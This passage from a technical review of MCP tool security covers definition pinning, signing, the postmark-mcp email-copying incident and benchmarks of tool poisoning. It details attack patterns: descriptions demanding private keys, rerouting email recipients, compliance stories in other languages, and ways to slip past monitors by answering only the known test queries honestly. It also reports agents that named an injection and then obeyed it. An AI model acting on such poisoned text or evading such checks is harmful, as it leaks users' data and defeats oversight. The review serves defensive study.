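Bharti's figures suggest that someone with ten servers would have to review roughly one to five changes in most months. On a typical day, 1.47% of registry entries changed in some way, or about 4.4 changes a month for ten servers. The short descriptions changed at a rate of about 2.4 per 1,000 servers a day, or roughly one every six weeks for ten servers. The estimate assumes that tool definitions change no more often than entries as a whole and no less often than the short descriptions.

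The changes would be unevenly spread. If 11.9% of servers change in a given month, independently of one another, none of the ten servers would change in about 28% of months. But a single server that changes often could require several reviews in a week.

The true number could be higher, because tool definitions contain far more text than a 100-character summary. Kraishan's program found about 16 tools per repository in those where it could recover any, so ten servers might have 160 definitions. One release of a server can change many of its definitions at once. The host should then present a single review for the whole server, because a user shown sixteen separate dialogs would learn to click through them.

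A few reviews a month is a small burden compared with the dozens of permission prompts a coding agent can produce in one session. But an organisation with 1,000 servers would have about 70 to 440 a month, enough to need a staff member or some automatic sorting.

In the updates that *SchemaCaps* examined, pinning whole definitions would have required 2,004 new approvals of existing tools. Of these, 807 were for changes to a description or title alone, so pinning only the input schema would have cut the number to 1,197. Requiring approval only when the new schema accepts some input that the old one didn't would have cut it to 693. But this looser rule considers only which inputs are allowed and ignores the values that take effect, such as a new default, so it silently accepted 22 changes that the paper's own, more detailed check would have flagged.

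For tools from strangers, a 40% reduction in interruptions does not justify ignoring descriptions, because doing so removes protection against the simplest rug pull. Sharif makes the same point in explaining why the MCPS hash includes the description. A host could reduce interruptions more safely by continuing to use the approved text, as ChatGPT does, and letting the user review new wording when convenient.

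Almost every change the user reviews will be legitimate. If one in a thousand were malicious, a user who reviewed 4.4 changes a month would see a malicious one about every 19 years. Few users would still be reading the changes carefully by then. The host can help by highlighting additions that would matter in an attack, such as a new free-text parameter, a mention of another tool, or an instruction to keep something from the user.

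Careful reviewers can also miss an attack spread across several small edits if they compare each version only with the one before. Each edit may look harmless, but together they can make the description harmful. If the host keeps the text from the first approval, it can show the total change as well as the latest one.

### What a signature adds

A tool's author can digitally sign the tool's definition with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text.

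The *Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI)*, a proposed extension to MCP, has developers sign each version of a tool's complete definition, including the permissions it needs. The client stores the version number and signature that the user approved. It asks for approval again when the version number changes, and the signature check fails if the text was altered under the old number. In a second variant, a central identity provider issues the credentials and can revoke them, which would disable a bad tool for everyone at once. Pinning can't do this because each host records only what its own user approved.

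Sharif submitted MCPS as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft ties an author's key to a web address and combines signatures with pinning. When a tool's definition changes, the client should alert the user by default at lower trust levels and reject the changed tool at higher ones.

The two methods detect different problems, as the table shows for a host that uses only one of them.

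| Event | Pinning only | Signature check only |
|---|---|---|
| The author publishes a poisoned tool from the start | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| A stranger imitates a known company's tool | Accepts it at first contact | Rejects it, if the host knows the company's key |
| The author corrects a description and signs it again | Asks the user | Accepts it |
| An intruder edits the description but lacks the key | Asks the user | Rejects it |
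| The author, or a thief with the author's key, adds a harmful instruction | Asks the user | Accepts it |

A signature proves who approved a tool's definition, but a malicious author can sign a poisoned definition too, and Sharif warns implementers not to treat a valid signature as evidence of safety. ETDI's plan to show users only "verified" tools could encourage that mistake. Signatures are most useful against impostors and intruders. They could also help with the 370 servers that changed hosts, because a definition signed with the old key would be good evidence that the same author moved the server.

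Pinning can't protect against a tool that was malicious from the start. If a user had approved Invariant Labs' poisoned adding tool and the host had pinned it, the fingerprint would have matched at every refresh while the tool kept requesting the user's private key. The host could accurately label such a tool "unchanged", but the user might take that to mean it was safe. The first review therefore matters more than any later one, and someone should repeat it when new evidence appears, such as a better scanner's warning about the same text.

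Any host can start pinning today on its own. Signing requires authors to manage keys, clients to know which keys to trust, and both to support the same scheme. MCPS also needs revision before it can work with the current protocol, because its August 2026 draft has the client and server agree on security settings during MCP's opening handshake, which the Model Context Protocol specification had removed a month earlier.

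Neither method reveals whether a server shows different definitions to different users. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) suggests a public log, modelled on the logs of website security certificates. Servers would submit each version of their tool schemas to the log, nobody could alter the entries afterwards, and a company's gateway could check that the version it received was on record. The paper offers this as future work, and it still needs a detailed specification. An attacker could still submit a poisoned definition, but security researchers would be able to read it in the log.

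## Catching a server that changes its behaviour but not its definition

A matching fingerprint shows that a tool's definition hasn't changed, but nothing in MCP ties the definition to the program that runs when an agent calls the tool. The author of a local server can release new code with the same definitions, and the operator of a remote server can replace its code without the client detecting the change.

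### One added line in an email tool

Postmark is a service that sends email for other companies' software. In September 2025 someone uploaded an MCP server called postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through a Postmark account, to npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. The security company Koi, which discovered the attack, found that the uploader had copied the code of Postmark's own MCP server from GitHub and kept its name. Postmark had never published that server on npm, so customers who looked for it there found only the copy.

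Koi counts fifteen releases that worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16 then added a line that blind-copied outgoing messages to an address at giftshop.club. Koi's monitoring software flagged a suspicious change in that version, and Koi's researchers found the line when they examined the code. The developer did not answer their request for an explanation, but soon deleted the package from npm. Copies that users had already installed kept running.

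An agent using the tool had no way to notice the blind copies. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* reproduces the full code of version 1.0.18. The tool's parameters include a recipient, a subject and a message, but nothing for blind copies, and after each email the tool returned a success message that named only the intended recipient. Snyk found no other notable difference from the last clean version, so the tool's definition would still have matched one the host had pinned. The server also continued to report its version as 1.0.0.

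A list of permitted network addresses wouldn't have stopped the copies either. The server passed the hidden address to Postmark's service, which it had to contact anyway, and Postmark delivered the extra email. The simplest protection was to stay on version 1.0.15, which meant missing any later security fixes, or to compare the two versions' code before updating.

Nobody has published a count of the stolen emails. Koi guessed 3,000 to 15,000 a day, assuming that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each of the resulting 300 organisations sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The true number could be far lower. The Hacker News (2025) gives a total of 1,643 downloads, including the clean versions, and the code that Snyk reproduced adds the blind copy only to ordinary emails, not to those based on a template.

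Koi describes a tool that became part of developers' daily work before it turned malicious. But according to The Hacker News, the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released version 1.0.16 on 17 September, so the fifteen clean releases covered about two days. That left little time for the tool to earn trust through use, although fifteen releases can look like a long history.

### Honest until call *N*

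*TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) models a server that returns honest results at first and later alters them. For call *t*, the server returns the honest result *r*ₜ when *t* < *N*, and *A*(*r*ₜ) when *t* ≥ *N*, where *A* is the attacker's way of altering a result. The switch depends only on the number of calls, not on what the agent asks. If *N* is 0, the server is malicious from the start. If *N* is larger, anyone who tests the server with fewer than *N* calls sees only honest results.

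The tool's definition stays the same in every case. The changes to its behaviour fall into three families, which the table illustrates with the weather tool. The last column gives the attack success rate for one variant from each family, first without and then with a monitor called SHIELD.

| Family | Harmless example | Variant measured, and its success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Structural violation: something is missing | The forecast arrives without its "provisional" label | Removing notes on how to handle the data: 90.8%, then 43.1% |
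| Semantic corruption: the content is wrong | The tool returns York's weather when the agent asked about New York | Real data about the wrong thing: 90.6%, then 74.0% |
| Scope expansion: the result reaches beyond the tool's job | The forecast asks the agent to mention the user's next calendar entry | Attempts to obtain secrets: 5% to 11%, then 3% to 11%, depending on the model |

The benchmark has 360 tasks, ten for each combination of nine variants and four subjects: finance, navigation, web browsing and code repositories. Rostamzadeh and colleagues ran them with GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.5 Flash, and allowed up to 15 tool calls per session. They counted only sessions in which the agent received an altered result. An attack succeeded if the agent's final answer adopted the attacker's version, and failed if it answered correctly or pointed out the manipulation.

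On average, 69.5% of attacks succeeded, from 60.2% against GPT-5 to 74.1% against GPT-4.1. The average would be roughly 66% without one variant, in which the server stops returning data. That variant succeeded almost every time because an agent can't answer correctly without the data.

SHIELD reduced the mean to 42.7%. It sits between the agent and the server and uses results from before the server's behaviour changed as a baseline. A quick check looks for suspicious fields and missing data, such as an empty list where earlier lists had entries. A statistical check flags numbers far outside their earlier range and results with too many or too few records. SHIELD can also have a language model compare a result with an earlier one, but the 42.7% figure relies on the first two checks. When a flag is serious enough, SHIELD sends the agent an error message instead of the result.

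These checks work best when an alteration makes the result look unusual. A stock price ten times too high stands out, but a genuine price for the wrong company doesn't, which is why attacks of the second kind still succeeded in 74.0% of cases. SHIELD also did little for code repositories, where the attack success rate fell only from 70.0% to 64.7%, perhaps because small changes are hard to spot in results with many varied fields. An attacker could also change the numbers slowly enough to stay within the range SHIELD has learned. The real-world figure may be worse than 42.7%, because the list of suspicious fields was partly drawn up with these attacks in mind.

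SHIELD wrongly flagged 7.7% of honest results. If false alarms are independent, an agent that makes ten calls to an honest server has about a 55% chance of losing at least one good result. That could be acceptable for a financial report, where someone can check the flagged figure, but would be a nuisance in routine work.

### Whether a clean history makes agents less careful

Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that the honest phase makes the agent less cautious, and that the same manipulation is far easier to refuse on a first call. They treat the high success rate as direct evidence for this, but they report no results for *N* = 0 and leave experiments that vary *N* to future work. Without that comparison, 69.5% could be the rate at which agents accept such results from any server, whether or not it behaved honestly first.

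Their other results suggest that the kind of alteration matters more than the server's record of honest calls. After similar honest starts, servers usually got agents to accept false data but usually failed to obtain secrets. An agent that receives plausible data about the wrong company has little reason to object on the first call or the tenth. A clean record could still have had an effect, for example by raising the success rate of attempts to obtain secrets from almost nothing to 8%. To find out, researchers would have to give agents the same altered result on the first call in some sessions and after several honest calls in others.

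TrustShiftProbe shows that agents often accept altered results from a server that has been honest so far, but it doesn't establish whether the earlier honesty is the reason. Evidence from other settings is mixed. A history of legitimate exchanges made the agent in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests more careful, while Anthropic's human testers became less careful over a session.

### What fifteen clean calls can show

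A clean record is still some evidence. If a server returns a bad result with the same probability *p* on every call, independently of the other calls, the chance of fifteen good results in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁵. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 18%, so after fifteen clean calls the agent can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 18%.

That is a weak assurance, because a tool that fails on almost one call in five would be useless for most work. The agent would need 299 clean calls in a row to bring the limit down to 1%, and 2,995 to bring it down to 0.1%. The calculation also assumes that somebody would recognise a bad result, and TrustShiftProbe gives reason to doubt that.

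The larger problem is assuming that a server misbehaves at a constant rate. A server that waits until call sixteen to misbehave will always produce fifteen clean results first, so its record will look the same as an honest server's. Suppose that among 1,000 servers, 980 are honest, 10 alter half of their results at random, and 10 wait until call sixteen. Fifteen calls will almost certainly expose all the servers that misbehave at random, and the chance that a remaining server is malicious falls from 2% to about 1%. But the ten servers that wait will all remain, and each will misbehave on the next call. A longer trial would catch these ten, but an attacker could have chosen call 200 instead.

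Waiting does put some burden on the attacker, who has to run an honest server in the meantime. A server's record also applies only to the version of the code that produced it. Good results from version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp were no evidence about version 1.0.16. A host can restart the record when it installs an update to a local server, but it usually can't tell when a remote server's code has changed.

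### Repeating old queries

Another approach is to save a tool's answers while the tool is still trustworthy, then repeat the same queries later and compare the results. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with up to 512 test queries per tool, which it generates from the tool's input schema. MCPShield also makes test calls, but it makes them before first use and asks a model whether the answers look suspicious.

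ProbeID removes details that change on every call, such as timestamps, then scores the difference between the old and new answers from 0 (identical) to 1 and averages the scores over all the queries. Since some legitimate tools never give exactly the same answer twice, it also repeats queries to the trusted tool and measures how much its answers differ. The tool being checked passes if its average difference is no greater than this self-difference plus a margin of √(ln(2/δ) / (2*m*)), where *m* is the number of queries. Chen and colleagues set δ, the allowed chance of a sampling error, to 5%.

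The margin is 0.06 with 512 queries, 0.24 with 32, and 0.51 with 7. If an attacker changes only one field in the answers of a unit converter that returns several, the average difference is between 0.13 and 0.18, so a check with 512 queries would catch the change but one with 32 would miss it. Chen and colleagues also tried a stricter score that counts any difference in an answer as 1. With that score, the same changes produced an average between 0.65 and 0.88, so 32 queries were enough to detect them.

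### Honest tools that changed anyway

A repeated-query check is useful only if honest tools keep giving the same answers. To test this, Chen and colleagues repeated their queries eleven times over eleven weeks on 59 tools from 16 public servers. Seven tools changed by more than their normal variation, although every server's recorded version stayed the same. The researchers found no sign of malice in any of the seven.

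Three were weather tools, whose correct answers change with the weather. A tool that recommends pages of Amazon's cloud documentation drifted gradually, from a difference of 0.10 after one day to the maximum of 1.00 after 55 days, while two other tools on the same server didn't change. The last three changed when the researchers reinstalled the tools' servers at the same version numbers, probably because this brought in a different version of a supporting library, which worded its error messages differently.

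So pinning a server to one version number doesn't guarantee that its behaviour will stay the same, even if nobody intends harm. A host that treated every change as an attack would cut users off from working tools. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues made harmless edits to error messages, and a full check with ProbeID rejected all 16 tools whose answers changed as a result. To use such a tool again, someone has to confirm that the update is legitimate and record a new set of answers.

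### What ProbeID caught and what it cost

Chen and colleagues also tested ProbeID with an agent, Qwen2.5-32B, on 16 tasks that used servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. In some runs, they secretly replaced each server with one that had identical definitions but gave some wrong answers. They then repeated the same calls on the original servers to find out which answers had been wrong. The table shows one run of each kind.

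| | Honest servers, with ProbeID | Altered servers, no check | Altered servers, with ProbeID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's calls | 1,417 | 1,575 | 1,323 |
| Calls whose answers the researchers could verify | 1,347 | 1,476 | 1,159 |
| Wrong answers among these | 0 | 93 (6.3%) | 20 (1.7%) |
| Tasks with at least one wrong answer | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls refused | 0 | 0 | 102 |
| Tasks scored as successful | 100% | 100% | 100% |

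ProbeID reduced the share of wrong answers by almost three-quarters, but the number of tasks that received at least one wrong answer fell from 15 to 9, which was still more than half of the tasks. Two further runs of each kind gave the same counts. For a user who needs every number in a report to be right, the number of affected tasks is more relevant than the share of wrong answers.

ProbeID refused 102 calls, all to tools that the attacker had altered and none to the honest servers. Some of the refused calls might have returned correct answers, since the altered tools weren't wrong every time. The agent also took a different path through the tasks in each run, so it isn't possible to match the refused calls with wrong answers one by one.

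The benchmark scored task completion at 100% despite ProbeID's refusals, but it gave the same score when 15 of the 16 tasks had received wrong answers. In one task, ProbeID refused all seven of the agent's calls to the altered unit converter, and the benchmark still recorded a success. The experiment therefore can't show whether the refusals made the agent's work worse.

The remaining 20 wrong answers came from two tools whose faults the test queries never triggered, so repeating the queries more often wouldn't have helped. One tool calculates a property of a matrix that the agent stored earlier. The queries named matrices that didn't exist, so the unaltered and altered versions returned the same error. The other tool converts several units at once. The query generator could produce only seven different queries for it, and none involved an altered conversion.

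The checks also took many calls. In the run with honest servers, ProbeID sent 135,111 test queries, about 95 for every call the agent made. A run with altered servers used the stricter score and only 32 queries per check. It needed 8,412 test queries and let through 22 wrong answers, with 84 refusals. That setting seems better for tools whose answers never vary, although Chen and colleagues picked it after seeing earlier results. Even 512 queries take less than a second for a local tool, but a full check of 96 queries took about four minutes for a weather tool that depends on an online service.

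An operator can also record the test queries, then answer those honestly while altering everything else. ProbeID can keep some of its queries secret by using a random selection each time, but the full checks in the agent experiment used the whole bank of queries. No set of queries would have exposed postmark-mcp, because the tool's answers didn't change when it began to copy emails. Like MCPShield's test calls, ProbeID's queries are unsafe for live tools that take actions, such as sending email.

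### Deciding after three interactions

SHIELD and ProbeID both compare a tool with its past. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRUST-BENCH, a benchmark that tests whether a model can use a short history to judge one proposed call. In each of its 1,970 episodes, a tool responds to three exploratory calls. The model then sees the record of these calls and the proposed call with all its parameters, and must either execute or reject the proposed call.

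A hidden rule makes the malicious version of a tool harmful only for certain calls. For example, one web search tool becomes harmful when a call exports the results, turns off cross-checking and citations, and meets one other condition. The matched safe control uses the same tool for the same task, but keeps cross-checking and citations on and doesn't export anything. These controls prevent a model from scoring well by rejecting every call that looks important. Two reviewers checked the initial pairs of malicious and safe episodes and agreed on whether to keep them in 94.7% of cases.

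Yan and colleagues combine both kinds of error in a score of 100 − 2*a* − 1.5*r*, where *a* is the percentage of malicious calls accepted and *r* is the percentage of harmless calls rejected. Negative scores count as zero, so accepting every call or rejecting every call scores zero.

| Judge | Malicious calls accepted | Harmless calls rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA-Guard, using Mistral-7B | 4.2% | 5.0% | 84.2 |
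| Word-frequency classifier with the same input | 9.1% | 17.7% | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.4, without special training | 22.2% | 80.4% | 0 |
| Search for suspicious keywords | 93.3% | 1.5% | 0 |
| Existing safeguards ToolShield and GuardAgent | 100% | 0% | 0 |

VISTA-Guard, Yan and colleagues' own system, summarises the exploratory calls, for example by counting warnings and mismatched identifiers, and gives the summary to a small language model trained on other episodes from the benchmark. Both the history and the final call mattered. A version based on Llama 3.1 rejected 89.0% of harmless calls when it had only the parameters of the final call, and 18.8% when it also had the history.

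Training explains part of VISTA-Guard's lead, since even a classifier that only counts words did far better than GPT-5.4 after training on similar episodes. A further test used kinds of tools that VISTA-Guard had never seen, so it is a fairer guide to how the system would handle newly discovered tools. In that test, VISTA-Guard accepted only 2.4% of malicious calls but rejected 25.5% of harmless ones. If one call in a hundred were malicious, it would reject about 26 harmless calls for each malicious one it stopped.

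More exploration can reduce the errors. On a separate set of 170 episodes, GPT-5.4 judged tools from their history alone. After one or two exploratory calls, it accepted everything. After three, it blocked 56% of malicious calls and rejected 29% of harmless ones. After six, it blocked about 89% and rejected about 27%, as inferred from the reported scores.

That improvement depends on the malicious tools leaving traces during exploration. In one published example, two of the three exploratory calls returned warnings that a file's checksum, a kind of fingerprint, had changed. A server that follows the TrustShiftProbe model, or one like postmark-mcp that hides what it does, might not return such warnings. VISTA-Guard would then have to rely mainly on the final call, which was a poor indicator on its own.

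Yan and colleagues note that they constructed the episodes instead of collecting them from real use, that three interactions can't capture everything about a tool's state, and that the test on unfamiliar tools is simpler than a real hidden attack. They also acknowledge that the benchmark gives agents a narrow choice between executing and rejecting a call. Outside the benchmark, an agent could often change the call instead. In the web search example, it could turn cross-checking back on, which would prevent the malicious version from doing harm and still give the user the search results.

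## Testing whether agents are cautious, and what the tests have found

TrustShiftProbe and TRUST-BENCH test how an agent deals with a tool it has already started using. Most other tests examine the first action a model chooses after reading a new tool's definition. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of valid cases in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. A low rate alone doesn't prove that an agent is cautious.

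### What a sound test needs

The test should start from an ordinary request, such as summarising a document, that gives no hint of an attack. The tester runs the request once with a poisoned tool and once with a clean version that has the same name, inputs and function but not the harmful instruction. Any difference in the agent's behaviour then comes from that instruction or from chance, and repeating both runs several times helps estimate how much is due to chance.

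For each harmful call, the tester also needs to record whether the model only proposed it, the host also sent it, or the server completed it. Proposed calls best measure the model's own caution, while completed calls better measure the danger to the user because they also reflect the host's approval prompts and network limits.

Finally, the test should measure how often the agent finishes the user's task and how often it declines a clean tool. The invented results below show why.

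| Invented results | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Tasks finished with the clean tool | 95% | 60% | 30% |
| Clean tools declined | 1% | 36% | 0% |

Only agent A is both safe and useful, although all three agents would tie in a ranking by attack success. Agent B has a low attack success rate partly because it rejects good tools, and agent C often fails to get any tool to work, including the attacker's.

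### MCPTox, the first large benchmark

Wang and colleagues released MCPTox in August 2025 as the first systematic benchmark for tool poisoning on real MCP servers. They produced 1,348 malicious test cases from 353 tools on 45 such servers, drafting the cases with language models and checking each one by hand.

Each case adds one poisoned tool to a server's genuine tools and gives the model an ordinary request. The cases follow three patterns, and in each the attacker wants the model to cause harm with a genuine tool, without calling the poisoned one.

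| Pattern | Example | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The poisoned tool offers what the user wants | The user asks for the time, and a clock tool's description demands that the model first read a private key | 36.7% |
| The poisoned tool poses as a background check | The user wants a new file, and a "security check" tool's description demands the key before any file operation | 26.7% |
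| The poisoned tool alters another tool's arguments | The user sends an email, and an unrelated tool's description gives a different recipient for "secure routing" | 46.7% |

The third pattern uses the same trick as Invariant Labs' email experiment. It probably works best because the model calls the tool the user would expect and changes only one argument.

Across 20 model settings, with some models tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning, the average attack success rate was 36.5%. The highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3% of cases, and 34.3% of attacks on it succeeded. When an attack failed, the model had usually done what the user asked and ignored the poisoned text. This protects the user for the moment, but the tool stays connected and the user doesn't know it is poisoned.

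The success rate leaves out some cases where the poisoned text influenced the model. In 18.9% of failed attacks, the model tried to call the poisoned tool directly, which Wang and colleagues count as a failure because a stealthy attacker would want to avoid it. If that share applies to all 20 settings, the poisoned text affected the model's choice of action in nearly half of all valid cases.

Weak attacks can also make models look safe in a test. MCPTox moved harmful instructions from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that puts them in tool results, into tool descriptions. The moved instructions succeeded 0.1% of the time against the small model Qwen3-8B, compared with 41.8% for MCPTox's own attacks. InjecAgent's instructions only name a harmful action, while MCPTox's descriptions also specify when to take it and give a plausible reason.

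Making an attack more emphatic helped little on average and sometimes backfired. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the third pattern succeeded 47.7% of the time without a tag marking the instruction as important, but only 6.4% of the time with the tag in front. The model had apparently learned to resist that kind of emphasis.

MCPTox records only the calls a model proposes, so it can't show how many would have passed a host's approval prompt or whether any data would have reached an attacker. It also doesn't report how models treat clean versions of the poisoned tools.

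### Judging an attack by its effects

Liu and colleagues' benchmark, MCP-TDP, consists of 32 cases built around false operating requirements. The tools run in a sandbox that the researchers reset before each test. After each test, scripts collect evidence, such as a new file or a request in a server's log, and a person confirms whether the harm took place. The benchmark also records whether the agent finished the user's task.

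The researchers ran every case five times with each of eight models. Attacks succeeded in 99.7% of runs with GPT-4o and 72.3% with Qwen3 32B, the least affected model. Every model completed the user's request in more than 90% of runs, so a user who saw only the agent's answer would usually have had no reason to suspect an attack.

These rates are much higher than those in MCPTox, even for the same models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 34.3% in MCPTox and 89.3% in MCP-TDP, and DeepSeek-R1's was 70.9% and 90.0%. The two benchmarks use different attacks, software and definitions of success. Because a rate depends as much on the test as on the model, two models can be compared safely only within the same test.

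Attacks succeeded 95.2% of the time through a tool that was already part of the agent's environment and 82.8% of the time through a newly added one. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to a bias like human trust in the familiar. That explanation is doubtful, because the agents had no history with either tool. The wording of the harmful text also differed, which could alone account for the gap. In new tools, the text was presented as a condition for using the tool, while in existing tools it resembled routine maintenance, such as uploading crash logs.

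The researchers also tested a filter based on LlamaGuard, a model that screens text for harmful content. With the filter, the attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 84.4% against GPT-4o but rose from 98.0% to 99.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper presents the rise as evidence that such filters can be counterproductive, but it amounts to about three of 160 runs and could easily be chance. There is stronger evidence that the filter stopped few attacks, probably because reading a system file to configure a tool doesn't look like harmful content.

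Some DeepSeek and Claude models carried out an attack, detected that the result conflicted with the user's goal, and tried to undo it, for instance by restoring a deleted file. A test that checks only proposed tool calls would miss this useful behaviour, although it can't help once a password has left the computer.

According to Shaikh and Montaruli, MCP Security Bench covers attacks at three stages of the protocol, and MCP-ITP automatically generates poisoned tool descriptions, which reached an attack success rate of 84.2% while evading detection.

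### Twelve configurations, 18 models and 45 attacks

Shaikh and Montaruli ran the broadest test so far, on 22–24 July 2026. They tested 18 models against 45 attack scenarios, running each model in eleven agent frameworks and directly through OpenAI's API, for a total of 9,720 combinations. Running the same models in different frameworks let them separate the model's contribution to resisting an attack from the framework's.

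In each combination, the agent had access to a genuine server with five tools, for reading, writing and listing files and for sending and fetching web requests. It could also use a malicious server with poisoned definitions. The workspace held a file with a made-up secret. A third program simulated the attacker's website and logged every request it received.

Shaikh and Montaruli then ran two independent checks and counted the attack as successful if either one detected it. The first searched the calls the agent had sent for the attacker's address or the secret, and the second searched the website's log for a request that arrived during the test. The researchers also reviewed 1,259 transcripts by hand, including every disputed verdict, to confirm that the checks worked.

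Of the 9,215 combinations with a valid result, 2,113 were successful attacks, or 22.9%. The evidence for them varies in strength.

| Strongest evidence of success | Cases | Share of successes | Share of valid results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sent a call that the attacker wanted | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |
| The attacker's website received a request without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The attacker's website received the secret | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |

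The proven theft rate is therefore 2.8%, about an eighth of the headline figure, but this underestimates the danger. In 1,067 of the 1,371 cases in the first row, the agent put the attacker's address in a call to one of the malicious server's own tools. These tools were dummies that only recorded the call, so the website could never have received a request. A real attacker's server would have received whatever the call contained. In another 290 cases, the agent read the secret file but didn't send it anywhere, which is closer to a failed theft. In the remaining 14, the agent used a tool that the scenario had put off limits.

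A second complete run gave an overall rate within 0.1 percentage points of the first, but 635 of the 9,720 combinations had a different outcome. If someone tries an attack once on their own agent and it fails, that is therefore only weak evidence that the agent would resist the same attack again.

### Results by model

The models differed enormously. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest rate and Amazon Nova Pro the highest.

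| Developer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5: 0.4%; Opus 4.8: 1.5%; Sonnet 5: 1.9%; Haiku 4.5: 12.5%; Sonnet 4.5: 14.5% |
| DeepSeek | R1: 3.6%; V3.2: 44.0% |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B: 4.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 12.4%; GPT-OSS-120B: 38.1% |
| Mistral | Large 2: 21.6%; Ministral 3 14B: 34.3%; Large 3: 43.7% |
| Zhipu | GLM-5: 24.3% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout: 28.1%; Llama 4 Maverick: 44.1% |
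| Alibaba | Qwen3-Next-80B: 29.8% |
| Amazon | Nova Pro: 49.7% |

Explicit refusals have become much more common in some models since MCPTox. Claude Opus 4.8 refused and cited the poisoned description in 223 of its 530 valid cases, or 42%. The older Sonnet 4.5 did so in 17 of the 453 cases in which it resisted. A refusal that cites the description is more useful than silently ignoring the text, because it alerts the user, who can then disconnect the server.

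Claude Fable 5's attack success rate, one of the lowest, excludes cases in which a content filter run by the model's provider blocked the request before the model produced anything. This happened mainly in two frameworks, CrewAI (43 of 45 scenarios) and Pydantic AI (25 of 45). A blocked request leaks nothing, so it would be unfair to count these cases as successful attacks, which would put the rate at 13.5%. But a filter that stops 43 of 45 tasks may well stop harmless ones too, and the experiment included no harmless versions of the tasks to test this.

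DeepSeek-R1's 3.6% is less convincing as evidence of caution. The same model had one of the highest rates in MCPTox, and 90% of the attacks in MCP-TDP succeeded against it. In Shaikh and Montaruli's test, its rate was identical across nine configurations, while most models' rates varied. One possible reason is that R1 rarely managed to call any tools in this set-up, like agent C in the invented example. Differences between the attacks used in the tests could also explain part of the gap.

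In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that the description contained a prompt injection and then sent the call that the injection specified. Shaikh and Montaruli call this "narrate-then-comply". Four cases are too few to estimate how often it happens, and the reason for it is unknown. But they show that a model's comments can't be used to measure its caution, since a tester who scored only the written reply would have counted all four as successful defences. A host could still use such comments by holding the next call whenever the model reports an injection.

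### Where the framework and the attack made a difference

Overall, frameworks mattered much less than models. Nine of the twelve configurations had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, a spread small enough to be due to chance. Two of the other three had unusually low rates for the mechanical reasons already described: Pydantic AI bans duplicate names, and AG2 failed to complete outgoing calls. The third, smolagents, had the highest rate, at 34.4%. It presents tools as Python code with explanatory comments, and the model writes code to use them. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that this gets around safety training based on the usual format for tool definitions.

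Individual models' rates varied more than the averages did. Across the nine similar configurations, the typical model's rate varied by about 10 percentage points, and Llama 4 Maverick's by 36.5. A developer who has chosen a model should therefore test it in the framework they intend to use.

Parameter binding attacks, which target the way the model fills in a tool's parameters, were the most successful. They worked in 51.9% of cases, compared with 27.2% for ordinary poisoned descriptions. False claims of authority within the protocol worked in only 3.3%, and instructions hidden in invisible characters failed in all 209 attempts.

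Most of these figures come from tests of only one piece of text. The main group of poisoned descriptions covers 26 scenarios, but judging by the number of cases, 11 of the 14 kinds of attack had only one scenario each. A better-written false claim of authority might have succeeded much more often than 3.3% of the time. The low rate for dynamic registration, 3.8%, has the same limitation. It also doesn't show that agents are careful about tools that appear in the middle of a session, because the malicious server didn't add a tool and the scenario's description only claimed that one had arrived this way.

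Tool descriptions in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compulsory compliance step succeeded in 66.0% of cases. Shaikh and Montaruli take this as a sign that safety training is weaker outside English. They may be right, but the compliance story also worked well in English, so it could account for some of the success. Separating the two effects would require testing the same text in several languages. A user who can't read the language would also struggle to review the description.

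### Gaps in the three tests

None of the three main tests meets all the requirements for a sound one.

| | MCPTox | MCP-TDP | Shaikh and Montaruli |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a successful attack | A proposed call to a genuine tool | Harm in the sandbox | A call the agent sent, or a request at the attacker's website |
| Repeated runs | Not reported | Five per case | Two of the whole test |
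| Finishing the user's task | Not measured | Measured with poisoned tools | Not measured |
| Clean versions of the poisoned tools | No | No | No |

For anyone choosing a model, the most serious gap is the lack of clean versions of the test cases. Opus 4.8's 223 refusals look like good judgement, and none was a mistake, because every case contained an attack. The test doesn't measure how often the model would refuse an honest tool with an unusual description, such as the official file server's notice to use a newer tool. TRUST-BENCH did include safe cases, and GPT-5.4 rejected most of them. That was a different task and a different model, but it is a reason not to assume that a model which refuses many attacks is accurate.

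Shaikh and Montaruli's test also consists of single requests, whereas an agent in daily use may read a poisoned definition and act on it hours later, after the user has approved dozens of other calls. The test mainly checks for stolen data, so it would largely miss an attack that deletes a file or corrupts a report.

All 45 scenarios build on published techniques, so a model may do well because its training included similar attacks, as Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge. Every model also faced the same attacks, whereas a determined attacker would try new wording until something worked. Attacks on Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email assistant, for example, succeeded in almost every scenario once the attacker could learn from failures. The 0.4% for Fable 5 is therefore not a reliable estimate of its rate against an attacker who adapts.

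### Whether more capable models obey poisoned text more

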